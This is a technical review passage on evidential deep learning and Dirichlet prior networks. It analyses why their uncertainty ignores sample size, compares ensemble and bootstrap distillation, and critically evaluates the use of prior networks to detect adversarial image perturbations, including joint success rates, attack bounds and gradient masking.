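The rows would make sense if β counted observations. A statistician who started from the flat Dirichlet and saw 100 labels for the ambiguous input, split evenly between two classes, would arrive at (51, 51, 1). After 10,000 labels with the same split, the result would be (5001, 5001, 1). A prior network with β = 100 has the target (51, 51, 1) in both cases.

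The theorem describes the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, but its target precision also applies to finite training sets. Every labelled example has a target precision of β + K, whatever its label, so a network that fits its training set reaches this precision on the training examples whether there are 500 or 50 million. How it behaves on new inputs between the training examples has to be tested experimentally.

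Shen and colleagues trained models with reverse-KL methods on samples of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on held-out test data. For both photographs and points in a plane, accuracy rose with the sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant. In a second experiment, they varied λ, a weight in the related methods that equals 1/β, and the estimated data uncertainty changed with it.

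### How Bayes' rule keeps count

The reverse KL loss closely resembles a Bayesian calculation, so it may seem odd that the sample size drops out. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point to an earlier result that Bayes' rule is itself the solution of a minimisation problem. For N labels of the same input and a flat prior, the posterior is the distribution q that minimises

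Σ_n (average of −ln π_{y_n} under q) + KL[q || flat Dirichlet]

The sum gains a term with each new label, while the KL term appears only once. The labels therefore gradually outweigh the prior, and the posterior narrows.

The labelled part of a prior network's loss has the same two ingredients, but training adds up the whole loss over the examples:

Σ_n { β × (average of −ln π_{y_n} under q) + KL[q || flat Dirichlet] }

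Here the KL term occurs N times, so the pull towards the flat Dirichlet grows as fast as the evidence against it. After dividing by N, the objective depends on the labels only through the share in each class.

If a coin lands heads in half of 100 tosses, Bayes' rule gives Dirichlet parameters of (51, 51), and the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.049. If it lands heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the parameters are (5001, 5001) and the standard deviation is 0.005. The prior network loss with β = 100 gives (51, 51) in both cases.

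Setting β to N would solve the problem for the coin but not for photographs. Each photograph usually occurs only once in the training set, so its evidence comes from similar images. A picture of a common dog breed may have thousands of these and a picture of a rare breed only three, so no single value of β can be right for both.

### The same loss under other names

Several later methods train a Dirichlet network without OOD examples. Shen and colleagues showed that two of them, though derived differently, minimise the reverse KL loss without its OOD term.

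Belief matching, from 2020, comes from variational inference. Its loss for an example with label y is

(average of −ln π_y under the output) + λ KL[output || flat Dirichlet]

Multiplying this by β = 1/λ gives the labelled part of the 2019 loss, apart from a constant. The posterior network minimises

(average of −ln π_y under the output) − λ × (differential entropy of the output)

The KL divergence from the output to a flat Dirichlet equals −H − ln (K − 1)!, where H is the output's differential entropy. The term ln (K − 1)! is the same for every output, so the same output minimizes both losses.

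The fixed-target theorem therefore applies to both methods. This is more surprising for the posterior network, which multiplies its estimate of the training data's density by the number of examples. But the network learns the features on which it estimates that density, so it can probably adjust them until the product matches the fixed target.

The 2018 evidential method fits the same scheme with a squared error in place of the logarithm, though its target no longer has a simple formula. The theorem does not cover one variant, which weights the squared error by a quantity that depends on the network's output. Shen and colleagues found that this variant performed no better.

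### What the precision measures

Even if the precision does not reflect the amount of data, it often detects unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the prior network working as an energy-based OOD detector, in which the energy of an input is minus the logarithm of the precision.

A 2020 training method by Liu and colleagues adds two penalties to ordinary cross-entropy, one for training images whose energy is above a chosen threshold and one for OOD images whose energy is below a second threshold. To show the correspondence with prior networks, Shen and colleagues set these thresholds to −ln β and −ln K, which are −4.6 and −2.3 for ten classes and β = 100. The method then penalises a training image when its precision is below 100, and an OOD image when its precision is above 10. The target precisions for a prior network are nearly the same, at 110 for training images and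 10 for OOD images.

One can also work out what the precision means when the loss includes its OOD term. At an input x, let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the labelled and OOD training data, and let γ be the weight on the OOD term. Averaging the targets as before gives a precision of

α_0 = K + βw(x), where w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + γ p_out(x))

With γ = 1, w(x) is the probability that x came from the labelled set rather than the OOD set, if both were equally likely beforehand. For three classes and β = 100, the precision is 93 where labelled examples are nine times as dense as OOD examples, and 13 where the ratio is reversed. The precision is thus a rescaled measure of which training set an input resembles. Doubling the size of both sets does not change it. An input unlike anything in either set has no target, because both densities are zero.

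This explains why the choice of OOD images mattered so much in the earlier experiments, and why a plain two-output network trained to separate the same two sets could match or beat a prior network.

Shen and colleagues tested two predictions of the detector interpretation. One is that a more extreme target should improve detection if the method only needs to push familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. They lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, which raises β from 10 to 10,000, and averaged the AUROC over four OOD test sets. Detection generally improved as λ fell. Tuning the method for detection would therefore push the mutual information of familiar inputs towards zero, even when few examples supported them.

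The exact loss should also matter little. To test this, they replaced the reverse KL with the squared difference between the logarithms of the output and target parameters. The networks detected OOD images about as well as before.

That result may not carry over to data with many ambiguous inputs. The replacement loss averages the logarithms of the parameters, so for an input with two equally likely classes and β = 100, it gives parameters of about (10, 10, 1). Their precision is 21, compared with 103 under the reverse KL, which is closer to the precision of unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-10 contains too few ambiguous images for this to affect detection scores clearly.

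### OOD training data and batch normalisation

The prior network did surprisingly badly in the same study. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set, its mutual information detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 72.6 and TinyImageNet images with 74.0. Malinin and Gales had reported 98.2 and 95.7 for the same pairs in 2019. Belief matching, which uses the same loss but no OOD training images, scored 97.5 and 87.4.

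Shen and colleagues traced the discrepancy to batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each unit's activations by their mean and spread over the current batch of images. When they trained prior networks with two common architectures, removing batch normalisation improved detection. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that familiar and OOD images affect each other's activations when they share a training batch, but not at test time.

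Their results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the training itself had gone wrong. The OOD training set was TinyImageNet. A network that had learned to give flat outputs for those images should also detect other TinyImageNet images, but this one did so with an AUROC of only 61.6. The loss also fluctuated strongly during training, and the researchers chose which version of the network to keep by its classification accuracy, which may have favoured versions that were poor at detection.

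These scores are weak evidence against OOD training in general, because other groups' networks performed well. But they do show that the method is fragile. Batch normalisation is common in large image classifiers, and adding the 2019 loss to one of them could produce a worse detector than training without OOD images.

### Whether any loss could do better

Bengs and colleagues argue that no choice of β would solve this problem. Learning a distribution over class probabilities from data would require several draws of those probabilities, but they are fixed for a given input, so such draws cannot exist. A Dirichlet over them can therefore describe only someone's beliefs, which depend on prior assumptions as well as data.

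Without the KL term, the loss is only the average of −ln π_y under the output distribution. If a coin has landed heads once and tails once, the Bayesian posterior is (2, 2), and its average loss is 0.833. A spike at a probability of exactly 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so minimising the loss leads to complete certainty after two tosses. The same happens at any sample size, because the logarithmic loss is convex and spreading the distribution around its mean can only increase the loss.

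The 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues also gives theorems about the case where the KL term is present. They require that the uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate, and that it vanish in the limit. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper claims that too large a λ violates the second requirement and too small a λ violates the first.

Shen and colleagues report that both proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a spike to 0. The correct value is minus infinity, because a uniform density on an interval of width w has a differential entropy of ln w, which falls without limit as the interval narrows. Since the loss subtracts λ times the entropy, a spike has an infinite loss for any positive λ and can never be the minimum. The claim about small λ therefore fails. The conclusion about large λ still holds in a stronger form, because the fixed-target theorem implies that the uncertainty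 never vanishes for any positive λ.

In a second paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman asked whether some undiscovered loss might work. For ordinary class probabilities, cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimises the expected loss only by stating their true beliefs. They looked for a loss with the same property for distributions over class probabilities and concluded that there seems to be none.

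The obstacle is visible in the definition. Suppose a forecaster believes in a distribution Q over class probabilities but states another distribution, Q̂. The expected loss is

Σ_c π̄_c L(Q̂, c)

where π̄ is the mean of Q. The spread of Q has dropped out. Let one forecaster believe in (34, 34, 34) and another in (1, 1, 1). Both expect each class with probability 1/3, so any given statement has the same expected loss for both of them. Whatever statement is best for one is best for the other, and it can't be the honest one in both cases.

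Shen and colleagues consider this result of limited relevance because it concerns losses that compare an output with a label, whereas evidential methods minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution. The objection is sound when the target comes from a source other than the label, such as an ensemble. It is less convincing for a prior network trained on labels, because the label alone determines the target. The KL divergence is then a function of the output and the label, which is the kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues studied.

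### Comparison with a reference distribution

If no true distribution exists, a critic needs another standard for judging an output wrong. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution based on repeated sampling. If we drew many training sets of size N from the same source and trained an ordinary classifier on each, the spread of the classifiers' predictions for one input would show how much the answer depends on which examples are in the training set. They do not call this reference distribution the truth, since it also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

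They proved that for any source of data, an evidential method's output differs from the reference for some λ and some input. This is a modest claim, because a well-chosen λ might still work. Their description of the mechanism is more informative. The KL term in effect sets an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and λ determines its size.

Their simulation tested several values of λ. Each input was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class followed a curve between 0.5 and 0.9. They estimated the reference from 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), and trained small evidential networks on the same kind of data. With λ = 0.01, the fixed target has a precision of 102 at all three sizes, but the reference should narrow as the sample grows.

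Without the KL term, the networks' 95% bands had close to zero width, as the theory predicts. With it, the bands were wider, but no tested weight, from 0 to 0.5, brought the outputs close to the reference. The difference was largest for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. These networks had no OOD training examples. Adding some above 0.5 would have widened the bands there, but the width would have come from the flat target, not from the data.

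### Whether the ranking is enough

Some researchers accept this criticism but still use the methods. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use evidential learning to predict which search results people will click. They show that their loss also favours complete certainty in theory, but defend the approach as a heuristic, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that it gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues concede that OOD detection needs only relative scores, and think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at it.

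The reply is sound for that task. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and changing β in K + βw(x) does not change how the inputs are ordered. Belief matching also scored 97.5 on SVHN, so a network can rank inputs well without OOD training data. But its loss does not guarantee this, because without an OOD term the target precision is the same everywhere the loss applies. The low precision on SVHN comes from how the network extrapolates. Extrapolation was less reliable when the network was trained on CIFAR-100, where belief matching scored 71.5 on the same SVHN images and the result varied by 9.6 points across five runs.

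The reply fails for tasks that compare familiar inputs. Suppose a data set has 5,000 pictures of one animal and 20 of another, and its owner wants to know where more pictures would help. The target precision is the same for both animals, unless the OOD training images resemble one of them. A trained network may still give the rare animal lower precision, but only because training fell short of the target.

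Other influences can also determine how a model ranks inputs by uncertainty. For example, Davies and colleagues found that precision was linked to class in the 2018 evidential method. The link was strongest in text classifiers built on the language model BERT, where precision alone predicted the class about as accurately as the classifier did. A threshold on precision would then mostly reject inputs from one class. Prior networks showed little of this link, so their rankings are more reliable in that respect.

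Comparing networks by their mutual information also fails. If a team collects ten times as much data and retrains with the same β, the mutual information should barely change, so the team can't use it to decide when to stop collecting data. If a hospital compares two classifiers by their average mutual information, the difference might reflect only their designers' choices of β.

### Taking the target from an ensemble

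Shen and colleagues trace the problem to the 2018 decision to replace the distribution over network weights with a single trained network. Without that distribution, nothing in the model represents what the data leave undecided, so the designer has to invent a training target. They propose restoring the distribution during training only, by training many networks, measuring how they disagree on each input, and training a single prior network to reproduce that disagreement.

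This is ensemble distribution distillation, which in its original form uses maximum likelihood. If the M members of the ensemble give the probability vectors π^(1), …, π^(M) for a training input, the loss is

−(1/M) Σ_m ln Dir(π^(m); α)

where α is the output of the prior network, called the student. If all members give nearly the same vector, the best-fitting Dirichlet is sharp. If they disagree, it is wide. The sample size now matters, provided that networks trained on more data agree more closely.

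With many classes, this loss depends mostly on the probabilities of the wrong classes. Ryabinin and colleagues analysed a student that starts from a flat Dirichlet, with a target that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the others. With 1,000 classes, the gradient for the correct class has a magnitude of about 7.5, while those for the wrong classes add up to about 8,600. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the correct class accounts for half of the total gradient magnitude. The target gives each wrong class a probability of about one in ten million, and the logarithm turns tiny differences between such small numbers into large penalties. The estimate is also noisy, because an ensemble of ten supplies only ten samples per image.

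Ryabinin and colleagues therefore summarised the ensemble's predictions before training the student. They first measured the disagreement as

D = Σ_k π̄_k [ln π̄_k − (1/M) Σ_m ln π_k^(m)]

where π̄ is the ensemble's mean prediction. This is the average KL divergence from the mean to the individual predictions, also known as reverse mutual information. The proxy target is then a Dirichlet with parameters

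β_k = 1 + π̄_k (K − 1) / (2D)

The following examples have two classes and an ensemble in which half the members make each prediction. The mean is always (0.5, 0.5).

| The two predictions | Disagreement D | Proxy target |
|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) | 0.0008 | (313, 313) |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.020 | (13.2, 13.2) |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 1.61 | (1.15, 1.15) |

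The spread of the target now comes from the ensemble. The student learns it by minimising the reverse KL, which helps here because of its gradients, not because of how it averages conflicting labels. Adding 1 to each parameter keeps the loss stable, but it also means that when the members disagree completely, the target is nearly flat and never concentrated at the corners of the simplex.

They distilled ten ImageNet classifiers into one. The student classified 77.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for a single network trained in the usual way and 79.0% for the ensemble. They also distilled ten English–German translation models. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unusual inputs, using entropy for the single network and reverse mutual information for the others.

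| Task and unusual input | Single network | Ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: ImageNet-O, a hard OOD set | 50.7 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| Images: artistic renditions | 83.0 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Translation: scrambled sentences | 80.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Translation: German sentences | 32.8 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Translation: French sentences | 27.1 | 73.6 | 60.1 |

The translation results are good evidence that the learned spread contains information missing from the mean. The student's entropy scored 15.9 on French sentences, far below chance, while its reverse mutual information scored 60.1. Entropy scored higher on artistic renditions, at 83.7, so the spread added nothing there.

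On ImageNet-O, the student lost most of the ensemble's ability. The proxy Dirichlets, computed directly from the ensemble's predictions, scored 62.9, so the drop came from training the student to reproduce them. This is probably because the student was trained only on ordinary images. It learned how much the ensemble disagrees about those and had to extrapolate to everything else, as a model trained with belief matching does.

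### Bootstrap distillation

The members of a standard ensemble all train on the same data. Shen and colleagues wanted the disagreement between classifiers to reflect the limits of that data, so they trained 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training examples, and distilled them with the likelihood loss. This approximates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which would require 100 new training sets.

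The resulting student passed the test that the other methods had failed. Its mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew. Its AUROCs on CIFAR-10, again based on mutual information, were also among the best:

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
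| Bootstrap distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

On CIFAR-10, belief matching nearly tied with ensemble distillation, although it trains one network instead of 101 and its uncertainty has no statistical meaning. Good detection on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that a method measures lack of knowledge. Ensemble distillation had a clearer lead on CIFAR-100, where it scored 78.1 on SVHN and 76.6 on TinyImageNet, against 71.5 and 71.4 for belief matching.

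The size of the bootstrap estimate still depends on the subset size, which is chosen by hand. Any two subsets with 80% of the data overlap heavily, so the classifiers disagree less than they would if each had a fresh training set. For a simple average, the standard deviation across such subsets is half the true sampling error, and subsets of 50% would give the right value. The fraction probably matters for neural networks too, though they are more complicated. The estimate's trend with sample size is therefore more trustworthy than its absolute value.

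The source of the disagreement also matters. Self-distribution distillation gets its varied predictions from random dropout in one network, which takes much less compute than training 100 networks. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its mutual information had an AUROC of 31.6, so it usually ranked a corrupted image as more familiar than an uncorrupted one. All these methods also assume that separately trained networks will disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which Malinin and Gales doubted in 2018.

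Newer methods no longer use the Dirichlet distribution. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* introduces *Gaussian distillation*, which treats each ensemble member as a random draw from a distribution over functions. The student outputs average logits and a description of how the logits vary together across members. Adding randomly sampled variation of this kind to the average gives new logits, much as training another member would.

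In that paper's comparison on CIFAR-100, the ensemble reached 81.4% accuracy and the Gaussian student 79.7%, while a student trained on proxy Dirichlets reached only 67.6%. A competing method from 2025 based on flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into plausible ensemble predictions, reached 64.2%. However, the Dirichlet student had the lowest calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of the students, at 7.4% compared with 9.5% for the Gaussian student.

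The low accuracy contrasts with the ImageNet result of Ryabinin and colleagues, whose student outperformed an ordinary network. Unlike theirs, the 2025 students were smaller than their teachers, so part of the gap may reflect how well each method works with a smaller student. The comparison measured accuracy, likelihood and calibration only on familiar images, so it doesn't show whether the Gaussian student is any better at recognising unfamiliar ones.

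## Training a prior network on adversarial inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs might also catch adversarial ones if a small perturbation makes an image unfamiliar to the network. Malinin and Gales (2018) tried this in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a year before they published the reverse KL loss. They pictured natural images as a thin surface inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation usually moves an image off this surface, into a region with no training data. The classifier's decision boundaries extend into that region and may pass closer to the image there than along the surface.

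Some adversarial inputs look like natural images and lie on the same surface. The network misclassifies them for the same reasons it makes ordinary mistakes, so Malinin and Gales thought it impossible to avoid them entirely. The others should be detectable if the network gives high uncertainty everywhere off the surface. A prior network seemed well suited to this because its designer can choose how uncertain it should be in a given region, which Monte Carlo dropout doesn't directly allow.

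### The joint success rate

If a system has a detector, an attack has to change the prediction and also get past the detector. Earlier studies measured the two separately, so the 2018 preprint introduced a combined measure, the joint success rate. For attacks on N natural images and a threshold T on the uncertainty, it is

JSR(T) = (number of perturbed images with a changed prediction and an uncertainty below T) / N

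Raising the threshold T makes the detector accept more natural images but also let more attacks through. Malinin and Gales report the share of attacks that get through when T is set so that this share equals the share of natural images wrongly rejected.

Suppose an attack always changes the prediction but leaves the distribution of uncertainty unchanged. Any threshold then accepts the same share of perturbed and natural images, so the joint success rate equals the share of rejected natural images only when both are 0.5. If the attack still leaves the distribution unchanged but changes the prediction in only a share S of cases, the two are equal at S/(1 + S), or 0.33 when S is 0.5. This value exceeds 0.5 only if perturbed images tend to have lower uncertainty than natural ones.

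The threshold behind these figures can be very strict. A joint success rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of attacks succeed even though the system also rejects a quarter of all natural images. One NeurIPS reviewer of Malinin and Gales's paper asked for the success rate at thresholds that accept 80%, 95% and 99% of natural images. These are all looser than the one above, so they would let through at least as many attacks.

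### The first tests

The preprint compared four classifiers on CIFAR-10: a plain network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary prior network with CIFAR-100 as its OOD training set, and a second prior network that also had FGSM images in its OOD training set. Both prior networks used the forward KL, with a flat target for every OOD input. Adding the FGSM images did not harm accuracy, as the second prior network's error rate of 8.2% was slightly below the first's.

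Malinin and Gales first used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector: FGSM and two attacks that repeat it in small steps. One of these two adds momentum by carrying over part of the direction from earlier steps. After ten steps, the two iterative attacks had joint success rates above 90% against the plain and dropout networks. The rate reached 80% against the ordinary prior network, but peaked at 15% against the one trained on perturbed images.

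The rates above 50% make the first three models look worse than they were. The attacks made these networks so confident in the wrong class that they were less uncertain about adversarial images than about natural ones. A detector that also rejected images with unusually low uncertainty would have caught many of the attacks. Malinin and Gales describe such a two-sided rule in their appendix.

In the second set of tests, the attacker knew about the detector. The attacker took the network's output for the natural image, swapped the values for the two most likely classes, and searched for a perturbed image that produced the swapped output. A perfect match would change the predicted class without changing any measure of uncertainty. The attacker tried to match the class probabilities for the plain and dropout networks, and the whole Dirichlet distribution for the prior networks.

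With perturbations of 40 pixel levels (on a scale of 0 to 255) and up to 100 steps, the attack reached the target class almost every time against the plain network. It succeeded only 45% of the time against the ordinary prior network and 40% against the one trained on perturbed images. Malinin and Gales concluded that with appropriate measures of uncertainty, "adversarial attacks are not a great security concern", but they called for tests against stronger attacks.

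The results did not justify that conclusion. The ordinary prior network was not trained on perturbed images, yet it was almost as resistant as the network that was. Ten steps of an attack that ignored the detector succeeded against it up to 80% of the time, whereas 100 steps of an adaptive attack, designed to evade the detector, reached the target class only 45% of the time. The two rates are not fully comparable, because any wrong class counted as a success for the first attack. But knowing about a defence should not make an attacker less successful, so the adaptive attack was probably weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, advises researchers to verify that adaptive attacks do better than any others.

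In 2019 Malinin and Gales found that attacks on prior networks changed the class and evaded detection more often when they matched only the class probabilities than when they matched the Dirichlet. They suggested that this was because two sharp Dirichlets in different corners of the simplex hardly overlap, which makes the KL divergence between them difficult to minimise. The 2018 comparison had therefore used the weaker attack on the prior networks and the stronger one on the baselines.

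### The 2019 training procedure

The 2019 method replaces the OOD images with perturbed copies of the training images and gives them a different target. A flat Dirichlet is a sensible target for an OOD image, which has no correct class, but a perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Malinin and Gales explained in their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers that, because the class is known, the network can be trained to predict it and to be uncertain at the same time.

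For each image in a training batch, the procedure first picks a wrong class at random. It computes the reverse KL from the network's output to the sharp target for that class, with β = 100, and takes one FGSM step that lowers this loss L:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇_x L)

The minus sign moves the image towards the chosen wrong class, whereas the version of FGSM described earlier moves it away from the right one. Malinin and Gales drew the perturbation size ε for each image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 pixel levels. The average perturbation is therefore about 24 levels, and about a fifth are 8 levels or smaller.

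The network then trains on the natural and perturbed images together, with the loss

L_total = L_in(β = 100) + 30 × L_adv(β = 1)

Both terms of the loss are reverse KL divergences to a target for the correct label. The target for natural images is sharp and sits in the corner for their class, while the target for perturbed images is wide but still favours the same class. If β were 100 in both terms, the method would be close to ordinary adversarial training, which also trains the network to give confident, correct outputs on perturbed images. Malinin and Gales therefore call their method a generalisation of adversarial training.

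### The targets for ten classes

The table gives the targets for a classifier with ten classes. The second row is for a point where natural and perturbed images are equally common and the network cannot distinguish them. For comparison, the last row shows the flat target for OOD inputs.

| Input | Parameter for the right class | Parameter for each other class | Precision | Mean probability of the right class | Mutual information |
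|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 101 | 1 | 110 | 92% | 0.035 |
| Natural or perturbed | 5.2 | 1 | 14.2 | 37% | 0.27 |
| Perturbed | 2 | 1 | 11 | 18% | 0.34 |
| OOD | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.37 |

The target Dirichlet parameters for a perturbed image are (2, 1, …, 1), so the mean prediction gives the correct class a probability of 2/11, which is twice that of any other class but far from confident.

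Some perturbations are so small that the perturbed image is practically the same as the natural one. The reverse KL then blends the two targets, as it does where labelled and OOD data overlap. In the second row, the parameter for the right class is their weighted average:

(101 + 30 × 2) / 31 ≈ 5.2

With a weight of 1 instead of 30, the parameter would be 51.5 and the right class would have a mean probability of 85%.

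A network trained this way will therefore be 92% confident on clean images only if it can distinguish them from perturbed ones. Even at a point where perturbed images are only a tenth as common as clean ones, the best parameter for the right class is 26.75, which gives a confidence of 75%. The predicted class should not change, because the right class has the largest parameter in both targets, but the confidence would be much lower than the classifier's accuracy. A clean image with the blended output would also have a mutual information close to that of a perturbed image, so a detector might reject it.

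It is unclear how often this happened in practice, because the 2019 paper does not report how accurate or confident the networks trained on perturbed images were on clean ones. Carlini and colleagues say every evaluation should report accuracy on clean inputs. For systems that can reject inputs, they also recommend a curve showing how this accuracy changes with the rejection threshold.

A network could avoid the blending by learning to recognise the perturbations. This may be fairly easy with FGSM, which changes almost every pixel by the same amount. However, a network that relied on this pattern might not recognise perturbations from other attacks.

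The loss also puts much more weight on the width of the output for a perturbed image than on its class:

| Output for a perturbed image | Reverse KL to the target | After multiplying by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.53 | 16 |
| Wide, leaning towards a wrong class | 1.0 | 30 |
| Sharp, in the corner for the right class | 18.3 | 549 |
| Sharp, in the corner for a wrong class | 23.5 | 704 |

A confident, correct answer has a loss 18 times as high as a hesitant, wrong one, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives the confident, correct answer the lower loss. The target also puts the logit of the right class only 0.69 above the others for a perturbed image, compared with 4.6 for a natural one, so an attacker who has moved an image into the uncertain region needs little further change to flip the prediction. The method therefore depends heavily on the detector, and ordinary adversarial training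 might better protect a user who ignored the uncertainty.

### What an attacker has to match

Malinin and Gales argued that a prior network's detector is harder to evade than one that uses only class probabilities. To go undetected, an attacker has to move the image into the region of the wrong class and reproduce both the differences between the logits, which determine the class probabilities, and their absolute level, which also affects the precision.

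Suppose a natural image has a logit of 4.6 for the right class and 0 for the nine others. The attacker wants 4.6 for a wrong class and 0 for the rest. If every logit came out 2.3 lower than intended, the class probabilities and their entropy would still match those of a natural image. But the precision would fall from 110 to 11, and the mutual information would rise from 0.035 to 0.154. The attack could therefore be detected using mutual information, but not using entropy.

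The attacker therefore has more conditions to meet, but they may not be hard to meet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the network has only ten logits, so the attacker has a lot of freedom even if all ten must match. Any protection has to come from how training shapes the network's outputs near each image, and only tests can show whether it is enough.

### Results against adaptive attacks

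For the 2019 tests, Malinin and Gales used the attack with momentum and the swapped class probabilities, which they had found the stronger objective. No pixel could change by more than 30 levels. The baselines were a plain network, a network with ordinary adversarial training on FGSM images, and dropout versions of both. They chose dropout because Carlini and Wagner had found it harder to evade in 2017 than the other detectors they studied. Each result is an average over five training runs.

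On CIFAR-10, the attack had a joint success rate of about 0.25 against the prior network after 1,000 iterations. Against the other models it reached 0.5, the value when the attack always works and the detector cannot distinguish its images from natural ones. Dropout made networks only slightly harder to attack. Malinin and Gales told the reviewers that even this small advantage came from a mismatch in the test, because the attack used the gradient of the average network while the predictions came from ten random samples.

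The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller, although the prior network still required many more iterations than the baselines. The improvement may have been smaller partly because CIFAR-100 has more classes. As with OOD inputs, adding classes brings the two target precisions closer together, and here their ratio falls from ten to two.

Malinin and Gales also tried transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it on another. They computed the perturbations on an identical prior network trained from a different random start. These attacks failed completely on both data sets.

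One reviewer of Malinin and Gales at first thought the results showed a joint success rate above 90% and better performance from dropout than from the prior network. After the authors replied, the reviewer acknowledged looking at the plots of the plain success rate, which ignores detection, and agreed that the prior network was significantly better by the joint success rate. This made the reviewer more positive about the paper, but not enough to raise the score.

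If attacks changed the prediction more than 90% of the time, a joint success rate of 0.25 means that the detector caught nearly three quarters of the attacks that did so. Almost all of the protection then came from detection rather than from keeping the prediction correct, as would be expected from a loss that rewards width much more than the right class.

### A bound of 30 pixel levels

The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is 8 pixel levels, and recent work such as *MemLoss* (2025) still uses it. The same reviewer called a bound of 30 a strange choice and later wrote that no other work on this data set used that bound. Malinin and Gales replied that they wanted to give the attacker more freedom to defeat the detector.

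Results at 30 levels are weak evidence of how the detector would perform at 8. Against a perfect attacker, the larger bound is the harder test, because every image within 8 levels of the original is also within 30. But real attacks may miss the small perturbations, especially if larger ones change the class sooner. Small perturbations could also be harder to detect, since they made up only a fifth of the training perturbations and the loss blends their targets with those of natural images. In 2018, the joint success rate against the prior network trained on perturbed images peaked within a narrow range of perturbation sizes.

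The choice also rules out comparing the prior network with the best defence of the time, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which researchers had tested at about 8 levels. Malinin and Gales did not test such a network. They adversarially trained their baseline with only one-step attacks, so beating it does not show that the new loss is better than strong adversarial training.

### Training with one-step attacks

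The reviewer also asked why the networks were trained on FGSM images and not on a stronger attack. Malinin and Gales answered that they had to generate new perturbations for every batch, and that iterative attacks would have slowed training. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations instead of the one FGSM needs.

A network can learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming robust. FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear around the image. If training bends the loss surface sharply near the data, the gradient at the image no longer points towards the worst perturbation, and FGSM produces harmless ones. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows this on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8 levels. Early in training, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did, but by the end PGD raised it much more. When the network was trained on PGD images instead, the gap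 stayed small throughout.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the name "catastrophic overfitting" for cases in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. According to *SORA* (2026), this can happen within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. In the 2020 experiments, one-step training worked with a random starting point and a suitable step size. Stopping early, when accuracy under PGD began to fall, also rescued some of the failed runs. But *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes fast methods of this kind as susceptible to catastrophic overfitting.

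It is unclear from the 2019 results whether the prior networks overfitted in this way. The varying perturbation sizes may have helped prevent it, because the network could not adapt to a single size. The joint success rate of 0.25 is also evidence against a complete collapse, at least under the attack that Malinin and Gales used. However, the adversarially trained baseline did no better than the undefended network in the end. Overfitting to FGSM and the large bound are both possible reasons.

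### Masked gradients

When a defence causes gradient masking, adversarial inputs still exist, but the network's gradients are no longer useful for finding them, so attacks that follow the gradient fail. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on a form of masking. They defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial inputs, and its accuracy under their attack was 5%. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences without masking.

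Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger bound does not increase the success rate.
- An attack without any bound fails to reach 100% success.

The 2019 results pass the second test, since transfer attacks failed and direct attacks sometimes succeeded. More iterations also helped the attacker, which is reassuring. But the transfer test was not very demanding, because the perturbations came from prior networks with the same training. If that training masks gradients, the source networks would have had the same problem. Perturbations from an undefended network or a PGD-trained one would have been more informative. Malinin and Gales also did not include an attack that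 uses no gradients, although Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one.

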